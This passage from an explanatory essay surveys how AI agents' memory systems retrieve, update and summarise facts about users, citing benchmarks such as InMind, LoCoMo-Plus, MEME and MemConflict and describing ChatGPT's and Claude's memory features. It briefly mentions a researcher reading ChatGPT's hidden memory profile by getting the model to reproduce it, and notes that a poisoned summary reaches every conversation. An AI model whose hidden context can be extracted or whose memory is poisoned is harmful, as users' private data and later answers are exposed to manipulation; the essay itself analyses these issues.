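InMind's results depend partly on the quality of the search. Li and colleagues ran each system with two embedding models, one producing lists of 384 numbers and the other lists of 3,072. The larger model got the needed fact into the prompt more often for all six memory systems, raising the share from 2.4 to 12.0 per cent for A-MEM and from 5.6 to 11.2 per cent for A-RAG. Li and colleagues suggest that an embedding model absorbs some knowledge of the world from its training text, which might make its lists for grapefruit and the drugs it interacts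 with slightly more similar. Many legal, religious and medical connections seldom appear in text in a way that would have this effect. The larger model dates from 2024, and a newer one might find more of these connections, but it would have to improve on these results by a wide margin.

Another attempted improvement, A-RAG, can search by keyword or similarity, read the results and search again, for up to 15 rounds. It still applied the fact in only 4.8 per cent of tasks with the smaller embedding model and 7.2 per cent with the larger. Li and colleagues argue that more rounds can't help an agent that doesn't know what to look for. Searching for what might make lilies dangerous to this user finds nothing, because no note resembles that question either. The agent would have to think of cats first, then check whether the user has one, and do the same for birds, toddlers and anything else lilies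 might harm.

This argument is less convincing for the macarons. An agent could search for "allergies" before writing any recipe, even without knowing about almond flour. A fixed set of searches on health, diet, children, pets and legal status could cover many of InMind's tasks. A-RAG ran with its default instructions for answering questions, so its score may be well below what an agent with better instructions could achieve. But an agent that ran these searches before every answer would load much the same facts each time, as an always-loaded profile does.

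#### When the model has the whole conversation

Some failures would remain even if the search missed nothing. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models remember a user's goals, values and circumstances when a later request doesn't mention them. For example, a user says they want to avoid distractions before an exam, and later asks whether to start a new television series. The researchers removed pairs of remarks and requests that had similar words or embeddings, had people check that a helpful answer depended on the earlier remark, and inserted the remaining pairs into long conversations from LoCoMo.

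GPT-4o passed 12.3 to 15.6 per cent of these LoCoMo-Plus tests with similarity retrieval, depending on the embedding model, and 14.9 to 17.2 per cent with three memory systems. Even when it read the entire conversation, it passed only 21.1 per cent. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 26.1 per cent. Failed retrieval therefore can't explain most of the low scores.

InMind's 84.0 per cent, which looks inconsistent with this, comes from a control in which the model saw only the needed fact and the request. In LoCoMo-Plus, the model had to notice one remark in a long conversation. The judging in LoCoMo-Plus may also have been stricter, since an answer had to acknowledge or adapt to the remark, and reasonable advice about the series could fail if it did neither. LoCoMo-Plus has no version with the remark on its own, so its results can't separate the effect of the conversation's length from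 the difficulty of connecting the remark to the request.

TriggerBench gives better evidence about conversation length. GPT-4o answered at least 98 per cent of direct questions about the relevant fact in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, but its unprompted reminders fell from over 90 per cent to under 40 as the conversations grew. The fact was always in the prompt, so these were failures to use it. The user's instructions can also make a large difference. GPT-4.1 gave the reminder in 57.4 per cent of tasks like the one with the cello, and in all of them when the user had also asked for a warning if they seemed to forget.

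Newer models that reason at length before answering do much better. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting gave 85.5 per cent of the needed reminders, compared with 37.2 per cent for GPT-4.1, but it also gave unnecessary reminders in 60 per cent of the control tasks. Better models may therefore greatly reduce failures to use a fact, but not failures to retrieve it.

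### Following links between memories

Some newer systems use the memories they find first to reach others. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SYNAPSE*, borrow the psychological idea of spreading activation, in which thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall. Their system stores memories as a graph. Links join successive turns of a conversation, and also join turns to the people, things and preferences that came up at around the same time. A search picks its starting points by keywords and embeddings, then lets activation spread along the links for three rounds. The main step in each round is

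*u*ᵢ = (1 − δ)*a*ᵢ + Σ *S* *w*ⱼᵢ *a*ⱼ / fan(*j*)

where *a*ᵢ is the current activation of memory *i*, *u*ᵢ is its new value before some further adjustments, and the sum runs over the memories linked to it. The strength of the link from *j* to *i* is *w*ⱼᵢ, and fan(*j*) is the number of links leaving *j*. Jiang and colleagues set δ to 0.5 and *S* to 0.8. A memory with an activation of 1 and four outgoing links, each of strength 0.5, would therefore pass 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 / 4 = 0.1 along each link. The final ranking combines activation with similarity to the request and with how well connected each memory is.

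In an example from the SYNAPSE paper, someone asks about "that guy from the ski trip". The question doesn't name Mark, but the search reaches a note about a break-up with him because he is linked to the trip. On LoCoMo questions that require combining several memories, SYNAPSE scored 35.7 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 27.0 for A-MEM. Zep, the best existing system, scored 35.5, only 0.2 points lower than SYNAPSE.

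SYNAPSE can link facts that share no wording, but only if something in the conversations has already linked them. The woman's allergy note would be much more likely to come up for a Thai menu if she had mentioned the allergy while discussing Thai food than if she had mentioned it while talking about a flight. HippoRAG 2, which also spreads relevance through a graph, got the needed fact into the prompt for at most 2.4 per cent of InMind's indirect requests.

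In *RippleMem* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the first memories found, identifies what information is still missing, and chooses which memories to expand from. The software then follows links from those to memories with a similar meaning or with people, places or times in common. If a dinner plan names a guest, for example, the link through that guest can lead to a note about what they don't eat. A language model judged 87.1 per cent of RippleMem's answers on LoCoMo correct, compared with 83.8 per cent for the best competing system and 83.1 per cent for RippleMem without the links.

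This method has a better chance of connecting dissimilar facts, because the model can use its knowledge of the world to decide what is missing. It would probably help more with a guest's allergy than with the user's own. Almost every memory involves the user, so a link through the user narrows the search very little. LoCoMo's questions are about past conversations, so the gain doesn't show that RippleMem would check for an allergy before giving a recipe.

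### Supplying the connection before the search

Groff's own method, the "prospective term", relies on connections recorded in advance. The user's commitments go in a ledger, each with a date or a condition and with links to the memories it concerns. When the date arrives or the condition is met, the linked memories get a higher score:

score = cos(*q*, *m*) × (1 + *Wb*)

Here *b* is 1 if an active, unresolved commitment points to the memory and 0 otherwise, and *W* is normally 0.3. With such a commitment, a memory's similarity score of 0.40 would rise to 0.52. No language model has to run when the request arrives.

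This raised the share of the 22 harder requests with the right memory in the top five from zero to 95.5 per cent. It never wrongly promoted a resolved commitment in 53 control tasks. However, Groff filled the ledger from the test's own answer key, so these figures are for software that records every commitment perfectly. The rule for recognising conditions, which uses keywords and dates, caught 13 of 16 reworded triggers.

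The ledger can link texts that share no words, as long as someone has written down when the memory will matter. If an entry includes an instruction to check for peanuts whenever the user plans a meal, the ledger might well retrieve it for the Thai menu. It would retrieve the entry about the cat for the lilies only if someone had thought of flowers when the user mentioned the cat.

In *Thinking Ahead*, Chopra, Chintalapudi and colleagues (2026) leave that thinking until the request arrives. In their method, Prospection-Guided Retrieval, a language model expands the user's goal into a short tree of plausible next steps, and the software searches for memories related to each step. For example, making macarons involves buying almond flour, and a search for almond flour is much more likely than a search for macarons to find a note about tree nuts. Of these methods, this one most directly uses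 the model's knowledge of the world to guide the search. Groff credits it with large gains in recall, but it requires running a language model for every request. It also depends on the model generating the right step, and the steps it generates for arranging a centrepiece may not include anything related to a cat.

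## Updates that reach some memories and not others

A search can also mislead an agent by finding an entry that used to be true. Suppose a man tells his assistant that he has moved from Leeds to Bristol and transferred to his company's Bristol office. The software compares this news with the store, finds the entry for his address and changes it. It leaves two other entries alone because neither resembles the news: "The number 6 bus gets him to the office in 25 minutes" and "His doctor is Dr Shah at the Hyde Park surgery". From then on, the city that the assistant has in mind depends on the request:

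| Request | Entry retrieved | City the answer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "Where should the shop deliver my sofa?" | His address | Bristol |
| "Find me a dentist nearby" | His address | Bristol |
| "When should I leave for a nine o'clock meeting?" | The number 6 bus | Leeds |
| "Ask my doctor for a repeat prescription" | Dr Shah | Leeds |

This assistant has less reason to hesitate than the one that planned the satay, because it has an entry that seems to answer the question. If it would not have suggested the number 6 bus with the new address in the prompt, its belief about where he lives is fragmented. If it would have suggested the bus anyway, that is a use failure. Dr Shah is a harder case because some people keep their doctor when they move, so the best reply may be to ask whether he has.

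The general difficulty, as Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe it in *SubtleMemory*, is that an agent must get the relations between its memories right as well as recall each one, because memories can reinforce one another, differ between contexts or conflict.

### When one change should cause another

*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein et al., 2026) tests whether memory systems that record a change also update the facts that depend on it. It uses 100 generated histories of about 35,000 tokens each, half about someone's daily life and half about a software project, with made-up names so that no model could answer from its training. In each history, the user states how some facts depend on others. For example, a user might say that they will switch to a drug called Thrynexol if their health condition changes to high blood pressure, and later report that it has. A Cascade question then asks what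 medication they take. An Absence question asks about something that the user said would change, but the user did not say what would replace it, so the right answer is that the current value is uncertain.

The six systems were keyword search, embedding search, Mem0, Graphiti, MD-flat and Karpathy Wiki. The last two keep memories in files. MD-flat has a model edit a single file, and Karpathy Wiki has a model write daily logs and compile them into articles. GPT-4.1-mini did all the writing and answering. The last column of the table shows how the same model did with the whole history in its prompt and no memory system.

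| Task | What the system has to do | Average of six systems (%) | Whole history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Recall | Repeat a stored text word for word | 62 | 100 |
| Aggregation | Combine facts from separate conversations | 23 | 27 |
| Tracking | List a fact's past values in order | 35 | 69 |
| Deletion | Stop reporting a fact the user has withdrawn | 17 | 45 |
| Cascade | Work out a new value from a rule and a change | 3 | 3 |
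| Absence | Recognise that an old value is now uncertain | 1 | 4 |

For the last three tasks, a system got credit only if it had also answered correctly before the change, so it could not pass because it had never stored the fact. Jung and colleagues call the systems' retrieval of unchanging facts adequate. That is fair for Exact Recall, where three of the six scored at least 94 per cent, but generous for Aggregation.

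The last column shows that GPT-4.1-mini did almost as badly on Cascade and Absence with every fact in its prompt. Most of these failures would probably have occurred without any retrieval, so the scores are not strong evidence of fragmented belief. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 35 per cent on Absence with the whole history but only 5 per cent on Cascade. When Jung and colleagues gave the older Sonnet 4 only the relevant facts, it scored 81 and 60 per cent. The models could often do the reasoning when given only the relevant facts, but not when they had to pick out the rule and the change from a long history.

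Jung and colleagues also traced one question through all six systems. The right answer had changed from Hyunwoo Nam to James Lee, but every system gave the old name. In four systems, the change was in the store but didn't reach the model that answered, which fits the pattern of fragmented belief. Graphiti's search, for example, returned the rule and the old name but not the change. In the other two, embedding search and Mem0, the change reached the prompt but the model still gave the old name, which is a use failure.

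#### What helped and what didn't

Jung and colleagues tried several obvious remedies, with little effect. They had a program optimise the instructions for writing and searching memories, removed the irrelevant conversations, and had Sonnet 4 write the answers, but Cascade scores stayed near zero each time. Raising *k* from 5 to 40 didn't improve Cascade scores either, though Absence scores rose to about 25 per cent at *k* = 20 with keyword and embedding search. At the two highest values of *k*, the rule and the change were both in the prompt for 45 per cent of Cascade failures and 84 per cent of Absence failures.

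Telling the model how to reason helped when it already had the facts. When it was told to find the rule, check whether the rule's source had changed and then answer, scores with embedding search rose to 34 per cent on Cascade and 41 per cent on Absence. Scores with MD-flat and Karpathy Wiki, which hadn't retrieved the change, stayed at or near zero. These instructions supply the method that the test is meant to measure, and using them for every question cut the Exact Recall score with embedding search from 95 to 55 per cent.

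The largest improvement came from having a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, maintain MD-flat's file. On 20 of the histories, this version scored 32 per cent on Cascade and 59 per cent on Absence. When Opus wrote down a fact that depended on another, it also recorded the dependency. When the other fact changed, Opus found and rewrote the entries that depended on it. A later search needed to find only one entry, which was already correct. Opus barely helped Mem0 or Graphiti, because they break conversations into short facts or relations and lose the wording about what depends on what.

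This version cost about $4.54 per history, 70 times as much as the original. It also got worse at other tasks, with Tracking falling from 70 to 20 per cent, perhaps because rewriting an entry can erase its earlier values. But if the software corrects the bus entry when the man announces his move, it no longer matters that a question about his meeting doesn't retrieve his address.

The man's case is harder than Jung and colleagues' in one way, because he never said that his bus route depended on where he lived. The software would have to infer that from general knowledge. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit conflict, in which a later observation invalidates an earlier memory without explicitly denying it. They built a benchmark of 400 such cases.

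### Competing versions of one fact

Sometimes the store holds two entries about the same thing, and the agent must choose between them. In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 12 users, each with about 52 conversations over four years. The histories contain three types of conflict. In a dynamic conflict, a fact has changed, such as the user's job, and the newer entry is right. In a static conflict, the user later says something false about a fixed fact, such as their birthplace, and the older entry is right. In a conditional conflict, both entries are right in different circumstances, as when a user prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

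The table shows the percentage of questions that each system answered correctly. MemOS is a different system from the MemoryOS in InMind's test.

| System | Dynamic | Static | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 36 | 26 | 71 |
| LangMem | 50 | 19 | 16 |
| Letta | 40 | 22 | 84 |
| MemOS | 38 | 44 | 84 |
| Mem0 | 12 | 19 | 77 |
| Memobase | 41 | 42 | 24 |

No system did well on all three. LangMem was the best at following changes but the worst at remembering when a preference applies. Tao and colleagues suggest that a system that updates well may still lose the link between a preference and its condition. The static scores are harder to interpret because the benchmark treats the first statement as true, while a sensible assistant given two different birthplaces might ask which is right.

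Most errors occurred because the correct entry wasn't among the top three that the system retrieved. LangMem's errors on dynamic conflicts were an exception. It retrieved the correct entry for 78 per cent of these questions but answered only 50 per cent correctly, so it had retrieved the correct entry for more than half of the questions it got wrong.

Tao and colleagues also asked the systems whether the history contained contradictory statements about the fixed facts, and none recognised more than about 25 per cent of the contradictions. Memobase gave the correct value 42 per cent of the time but recognised only 7 per cent of the contradictions. Its search may often have returned only one of the versions, leaving the model with nothing to contradict it.

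Rewording the questions so that they no longer named the fact lowered the systems' average accuracy by only about two points. That is far less than the drop between direct questions and indirect requests in InMind, probably because the reworded questions still ask for the fact. All six systems did worse when 20 to 25 conversations separated the competing versions than when 5 to 10 did. Tao and colleagues suggest that a system is more likely to retrieve or connect versions that the user stated close together.

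### Entries that carry probabilities

One proposed remedy is to store how well supported each entry is. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose calls to an online service time out several times. An ordinary memory might record that the service has failed, and the agent would then avoid it and never find out that it was only busy. BeliefMem keeps both explanations, with a probability for each, and shows them to the model together.

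A language model reads each new observation and rates from 0 to 1 how strongly it supports a conclusion. If the conclusion is new, this rating becomes its probability *p*, kept between 0.7 and 0.9. Each further observation with strength Δ raises *p* by what is known as a noisy-OR rule:

*p*ₙₑw = min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

The rule treats the pieces of evidence as independent, so the conclusion is false only if every piece is misleading. Suppose "lives in Leeds" has a probability of 0.8 and the man then mentions his Leeds flat, which the model rates as evidence of strength 0.5. The new probability is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

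When he announces his move, BeliefMem adds "lives in Bristol" with confidence of up to 0.9. It also cuts "lives in Leeds" to 0.25, as it does to any conclusion when new evidence supports a rival about the same attribute. The two numbers needn't add up to 1, and Liao and colleagues describe them as confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities.

The cut to 0.25 is the same however much evidence had built up. If the man later mentions "my place in Leeds", meaning a flat he now rents out, the model might take this as evidence with strength 0.7 that he lives there. Leeds would rise to 1 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.775, and Bristol would fall to 0.25. BeliefMem keeps Bristol available, which is better than deleting it, but one misread remark would have moved Leeds above Bristol.

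Even so, BeliefMem did well in Liao and colleagues' tests. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, it succeeded 59.9 per cent of the time, against 54.0 per cent for the next best method. Its success rate fell to 28.7 per cent when it kept only the most likely conclusion about each attribute, but only to 51.8 per cent when it kept every conclusion and hid the probabilities, so most of the benefit came from showing the model the alternatives. Hiding the probabilities did more damage on LoCoMo's questions, where it lowered the score from 42.4 to 28.5. Liao and colleagues also planted wrong conclusions in the store and then supplied a mixture of accurate and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of these conclusions as a memory that stored one conclusion at a time.

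None of these tests checks whether an agent acts on the same belief in different contexts. BeliefMem can help an agent do this when the competing entries concern one attribute, because it stores and retrieves them as a group. A request that retrieves the Leeds entry should then also retrieve the Bristol entry. This depends on the software grouping the two entries correctly. It identifies an attribute partly by its subject and predicate, so it might store "lives in Leeds" and "moved to Bristol" separately.

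BeliefMem doesn't update the entries about the bus or Dr Shah after the move. His doctor is a different attribute from his address, so "His doctor is Dr Shah" keeps its earlier probability. If a request retrieves only that entry, the model receives an old fact with a high probability.

A probability can also measure a memory's usefulness rather than its truth. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes BEAM, which estimates how likely a stored lesson is to help with the current task. BEAM represents the estimate as a probability distribution, so a lesson that worked in its only attempt is treated differently from one that worked in 97 of 100. The estimate is meant to vary with the task, which suits a programming technique that works only on small problems. It isn't designed to give an agent one consistent view of where someone lives.

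### Entries marked as superseded

The other proposed remedy is to mark an entry as superseded when a newer one replaces it. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval* (Flynt, 2026) presents Tenure, a system that excludes superseded entries before it ranks the rest. Tenure keeps the superseded entries in a linked history, so when a request uses an outdated name, it can follow the links to the current entry.

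Flynt compared Tenure with 12 other configurations on a store of 35 entries, scoring what each one retrieved rather than how a model answered. In the cases that called for a search, everything Tenure returned was relevant. On average, 47 per cent of what the next best configuration returned was relevant, and only 6 per cent for Mem0, although Mem0 found nearly all of the relevant entries. Flynt designed both Tenure and the benchmark, and the store is tiny, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how Tenure would do on years of real conversations.

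When memory holds two versions of one fact, marking the old one as superseded solves the problem more completely than adding probabilities. Once the software has marked the Leeds address, any ordinary request that retrieves an address gets the Bristol one. The two versions never have to appear in the same prompt. The software does have to match them once, when it writes the new entry, and a check that compares only similar entries can miss a replacement that is worded differently.

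Marking the wrong entry as outdated would make the agent consistently wrong. In the static conflicts that Tao and colleagues tested, a rule that favors the newest statement would mark the true birthplace as outdated. In the conditional conflicts, it might do the same to the entry about morning coffee as soon as the user mentioned milk. An agent that retrieved the old and new entries in different contexts would at least be right in some of them.

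Like probabilities, marking outdated facts doesn't update the facts that depend on them. Mem0 can update or delete an entry that a new fact contradicts, and Graphiti records when a fact stopped being true, yet they scored only 3 and 2 per cent on Cascade in Jung and colleagues' main test. That the man lives in Bristol doesn't contradict the statement that Dr Shah is his doctor, so neither kind of check would obviously flag that statement.

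The software could instead link both the bus and Dr Shah to his address when it first stores them, much as Opus recorded dependencies in MD-flat's file. When he moved, it could then follow the links to both entries, which a search for "Bristol" would not find. It couldn't supply a new doctor's name, but it could mark the entry for Dr Shah as uncertain. The next time the man wanted a prescription, the assistant would have a reason to ask whether he had changed doctors before it wrote to a surgery in Leeds.

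## Memory summaries that are loaded into every conversation

An always-loaded summary is part of every prompt, so if it contained the man's new address, the assistant would read the address when he asked for a repeat prescription as well as when he ordered the sofa.

Let *S* be the summary and *R*(*q*) the entries that a search returns for the request *q*. The stored information that can guide the answer is then

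*S* ∪ *R*(*q*)

When a summary is loaded into every conversation, any two requests share at least *S*, whereas with retrieval alone they may have no stored information in common. A line in *S* about the woman's peanut allergy would appear in all three rows of her assistant's access table, including the one for the Thai menu. On InMind's indirect requests, an agent with a file of this kind applied the needed fact in 68.8 per cent of tasks, far more than with any retrieval system.

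A model that rewrites the whole summary after the move to Bristol reads the entries for the bus route and the doctor along with the new address, so it is more likely to correct them. Claude Opus 4.7 made similar corrections to the single file it maintained in MEME.

A model may act on different beliefs in different conversations even when each one loads the same summary. It can overlook a line in the summary, and the summary can contradict itself. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that if two rules in their instruction files conflict, Claude may follow either one.

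### ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI released ChatGPT's first memory feature in April 2024. If a user asked ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July, for example, it would add a line to a list of "saved memories". OpenAI acknowledged in *Dreaming*, a 2026 post, that the model relied on strong cues like this before saving anything, and that the saved lines tended to go out of date.

Shlok Khemani spent a year reverse-engineering the memory of ChatGPT and other chatbots. In *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* (2026), he reports that the software put the whole list of memories in every prompt. When he gave his talk in San Francisco, his own list still included a line that he was going to Bengaluru.

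In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that it calls dreaming. It goes through the user's past conversations and writes down what seems useful, even if the user hasn't asked it to remember anything. According to Khemani, it did this every few days and added the resulting profile to every new conversation. His profile had 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens, mostly dense strings of keywords that the model could connect to whatever he was discussing. ChatGPT's settings didn't show the profile, and he could read it only by getting the model to reproduce it.

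The system that OpenAI launched in June 2026 builds on dreaming and also revises memories as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system has stored. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to run dreaming for free users to about a fifth of what it had been, which made it practical to offer them the feature.

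The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports the results of OpenAI's own tests comparing the three generations. The success rate for recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5 per cent in 2024 to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent. On questions whose right answer changes with time, the success rate rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent in 2026.

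Of these tests, the preference test is most like the case of the woman's menu. In one of OpenAI's examples, a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. The newest system still failed this test almost 30% of the time. OpenAI designed the tests itself, and if it ran each generation of memory with that year's models, part of the improvement came from better models rather than better memory.

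Users can't easily tell what the model now reads. Khemani points out that the page they see is a language model's summary of the profile, which is itself a language model's summary of their conversations. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the visible summary can leave out details that ChatGPT can use. And ChatGPT searches past conversations only when a search seems likely to improve the answer.

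### Claude's memory

When Anthropic first gave Claude a memory of past conversations, in August 2025, the memory relied on search. Each new conversation started with no information about the user, but Claude could call two tools. One searched past conversations, and the other fetched recent ones, optionally from a range of dates. Willison (2025) confirmed this in *Claude Memory* by asking Claude to list its tools. The woman's allergy could have affected her menu only if Claude had used one of these tools to look for it.

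Anthropic added a summary that September, at first only for Team plan customers. Free users had it by March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). The software rebuilt the summary every 24 hours and supplied it to every new conversation outside a project. Khemani puts it at about 1,000 tokens, a quarter the length of ChatGPT's profile, and notes that it used complete sentences and that users could read and edit it. By mid-2026 both products had a profile for some facts and search tools for the rest.

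On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate, categorized entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can use the new date without waiting for a daily rebuild. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* still describes the older summary for some Enterprise customers. In August, the company extended the new memory to Cowork, the product in which Claude carries out longer office tasks. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives an example in which a company has changed its name, the user corrects it in one short file, and every later conversation uses the new name.

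These documents don't state that Claude reads every topic each time. If the software loads all the topic files, they amount to a summary split across several files. If Claude opens only the files that seem relevant, as it does with topic files in Claude Code, it might plan the woman's dinner without opening the file about her diet. The company name example fits either design, because any conversation that opens the corrected file will find the new name. So Claude's picture of a user may now be about as consistent across conversations as it was under the daily summary, or less consistent.

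### What summaries get wrong

A thousand tokens is roughly 750 words, which is very little for a year of conversations. The model that writes the summary has to predict which details a later request will need, and it will often keep broad facts and drop specifics. It might record that the woman often cooks for friends but leave out which of them can't eat sesame.

A summary can also record a possibility as a fact. Khemani's ChatGPT profile listed trips to both Thailand and Turkey in overlapping periods of 2025. He had discussed both countries with ChatGPT while choosing between them, but he went to Thailand and has never been to Turkey. He and his partner made the decision in person, so ChatGPT couldn't learn of it from that conversation. It also didn't correct the profile after he connected his email, which contained flight and hotel bookings for Thailand. Khemani can forgive the missing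 information, but it frustrates him that ChatGPT never asked which trip he had taken, despite the overlapping dates.

The original conversations showed a man choosing between two destinations, and a model that searched them would have had little reason to think he had visited both. The summary left out that he was still deciding. It also put the trip to Turkey in every prompt, so the error could affect a restaurant recommendation or a question about travel insurance as easily as a question about past holidays. An agent that relied on retrieval would have made the mistake only when it retrieved the false entry. Egan thinks some minds are better off fragmented because fragmentation contains errors in this way. Containment also matters for security, since a poisoned summary reaches every conversation.

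A user who can find an error in a memory summary can correct it once for all later conversations, whereas a store of separate entries may contain the same mistake in several places. Khemani couldn't do this in 2025 because his profile wasn't visible in ChatGPT's settings.

### What happens when a model keeps rewriting its memory

The software that maintains a profile usually starts from the previous version, so an error in one version can shape the next. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied this with agents that write down general lessons from their past tasks. When the researchers tested an agent, they put all its lessons in the prompt, so failed retrieval can't explain the results.

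Their clearest test used 19 puzzles of the ARC-AGI type, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had already solved all 19 without any memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles. When it processed all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54 per cent as the share of puzzles that it failed, but in the results this is roughly the share that it still solved.)

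The fall from 100 per cent probably exaggerates the damage, because Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles that the model had already solved, and it might not have solved all of them again. They also ran a larger test ten times on 33 puzzles, which gives a fairer baseline. The model averaged 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 per cent after one pass of writing lessons and 38.5 per cent after ten. It solved all 33 puzzles at least once in ten attempts without memory, but only 20 after ten passes.

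Stronger models didn't prevent the decline, and neither did letting agents inspect, revise and delete their memories as they liked in another test. The table shows the percentage of puzzles those agents solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

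All four did better with memory at first and then got worse, though Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its score without memory. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so the longer prompt didn't cause the decline.

Zhang and colleagues then varied how GPT-5.4 could update its lessons. With ordinary rewriting, it scored 43.2 per cent after 400 steps. When it could add lessons but not change old ones, it scored 50.0, and when it also couldn't see the old lessons while writing new ones, it scored 70.0. With worked solutions and no lessons, it scored 76.6. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but by these figures, seeing old lessons while writing new ones lowered the score more. The agents also lumped different kinds of puzzle together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

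In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, a lesson-writing method called ACE beat the original records with two of the four models. But in ALFWorld's household tasks, the original records beat every lesson-writing method with all three models tested.

A personal profile mainly has to preserve facts, which is easier than drawing general lessons, so rewriting may damage it less. But the error about Khemani's trip to Turkey is of the same kind, because the profile recorded his plan without its condition. By his account, ChatGPT also updates an existing profile with new conversations, much like the schedule that did worst in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and summarising them only selectively. ChatGPT and Claude both keep past conversations unless the user deletes them, so either company could rebuild a profile from those conversations instead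 of revising the previous version.

### The cost of loading a profile every time

Khemani divides the cost of a profile into the cost of updating it and the cost of having the model read it:

cost = updates × cost per update + conversations × profile length × price per token

For example, suppose someone has 300 conversations a month, reading a million tokens costs $2, and a search returns five entries of 40 tokens each. These figures are invented, but Khemani reports the two profile lengths. The table shows only the reading cost.

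| Memory | Tokens per conversation | Tokens per month | Reading cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five retrieved entries | 200 | 60,000 | $0.12 |
| Profile of 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 300,000 | $0.60 |
| Profile of 4,000 tokens | 4,000 | 1,200,000 | $2.40 |

The long profile costs 20 times as much to read as the retrieved entries if each memory is read once per conversation. Chat software often resends the whole prompt with every message, which multiplies the cost. Caching, in which the provider reuses the model's work on text it has already read, can offset much of that increase.

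Updating narrows the cost gap between the two profiles. If each update costs five cents, ten updates a month bring the long profile's total to $2.90, and daily updates bring the short one's to $2.10. ChatGPT used a longer profile with fewer updates, while Claude used a shorter summary updated daily. Retrieval also costs money to maintain, because most systems use a model to extract the entries.

These sums are trivial for one user, but for 100 million users like this one, reading the long profile would cost $228 million a month more than reading five retrieved entries. OpenAI reports hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, which helps explain why it worked to make dreaming cheaper.

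Besides saving money, keeping a profile short helps the model use it reliably. Anthropic advises users of Claude Code to keep each instruction file under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer files less reliably. Khemani imagines a 400,000-token profile for a designer with unlimited computing power. It would cost this user $240 a month, and the model might overlook the allergy, as models often overlook a remark in a long transcript.

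### Reasons to keep some memories apart

Users don't always want an agent to draw on everything they have told it. Willison recounts in *llm-memory* (2026) that in May 2025 he gave ChatGPT a photograph of his dog and asked for a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay" to the picture, and said it had done so partly because he had mentioned being there. Memory also spoiled an experiment in which he asked a model to guess where a photograph was taken. Earlier chats had given away his location, so he had to start over.

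Willison wanted memory that stayed within a project, and OpenAI added it that August. With project-only memory on, ChatGPT can use other conversations in the same project. It doesn't use saved memories from outside the project or carry anything from the project into other conversations. Claude gives every project its own memory. Willison quotes Anthropic's reasons, which include keeping confidential discussions separate from general work.

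Project memory fragments an agent's beliefs on purpose. If a consultant works for two competing firms, her assistant shouldn't use one firm's prices when it drafts a bid for the other, however useful they would be. She can also predict which memories the agent will have available, because that depends on the project, not on how she words a request. But separating memories by project also excludes helpful facts. If the woman plans her Thai dinner in a project for Saturday's party, the agent won't account for an allergy she mentioned outside that project.

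Privacy is another reason to leave facts out of a shared memory. By default, Claude doesn't save health information, so it wouldn't save the woman's allergy unless she turned on a setting for sensitive topics. Anthropic suggests turning it on for nearly the same purpose, so that Claude considers a gluten allergy when suggesting recipes. Claude never saves immigration status, even with the setting on, so InMind's user with a pending application for US residence couldn't rely on Claude's saved memory for a warning about a trip to Canada.

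Many people would accept that in return for keeping such facts out of a company's files about them. But on paid plans, Claude can still find the facts by searching past conversations, except incognito chats and chats in other projects. A direct question about the residence application might lead Claude to find the old conversation, while a request for a Canadian itinerary might not prompt a search. In that case, the privacy rule would fragment a belief that could have been uniform.

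### Deciding what every conversation shares

An agent with both a summary and search always has what is in the summary, but it has other memories only when a search finds them. Suppose the woman's summary includes her peanut allergy but not that her guest Omar can't eat sesame. If she asks what Omar can't eat, the assistant searches and finds the answer. But if she asks for a menu for eight, it leaves out peanuts and suggests sesame noodles. Its belief about her allergy no longer depends on the context, but its belief about Omar's restriction still does. The summary might even make the model less likely to search, because the model already has some dietary information and may assume it is complete.

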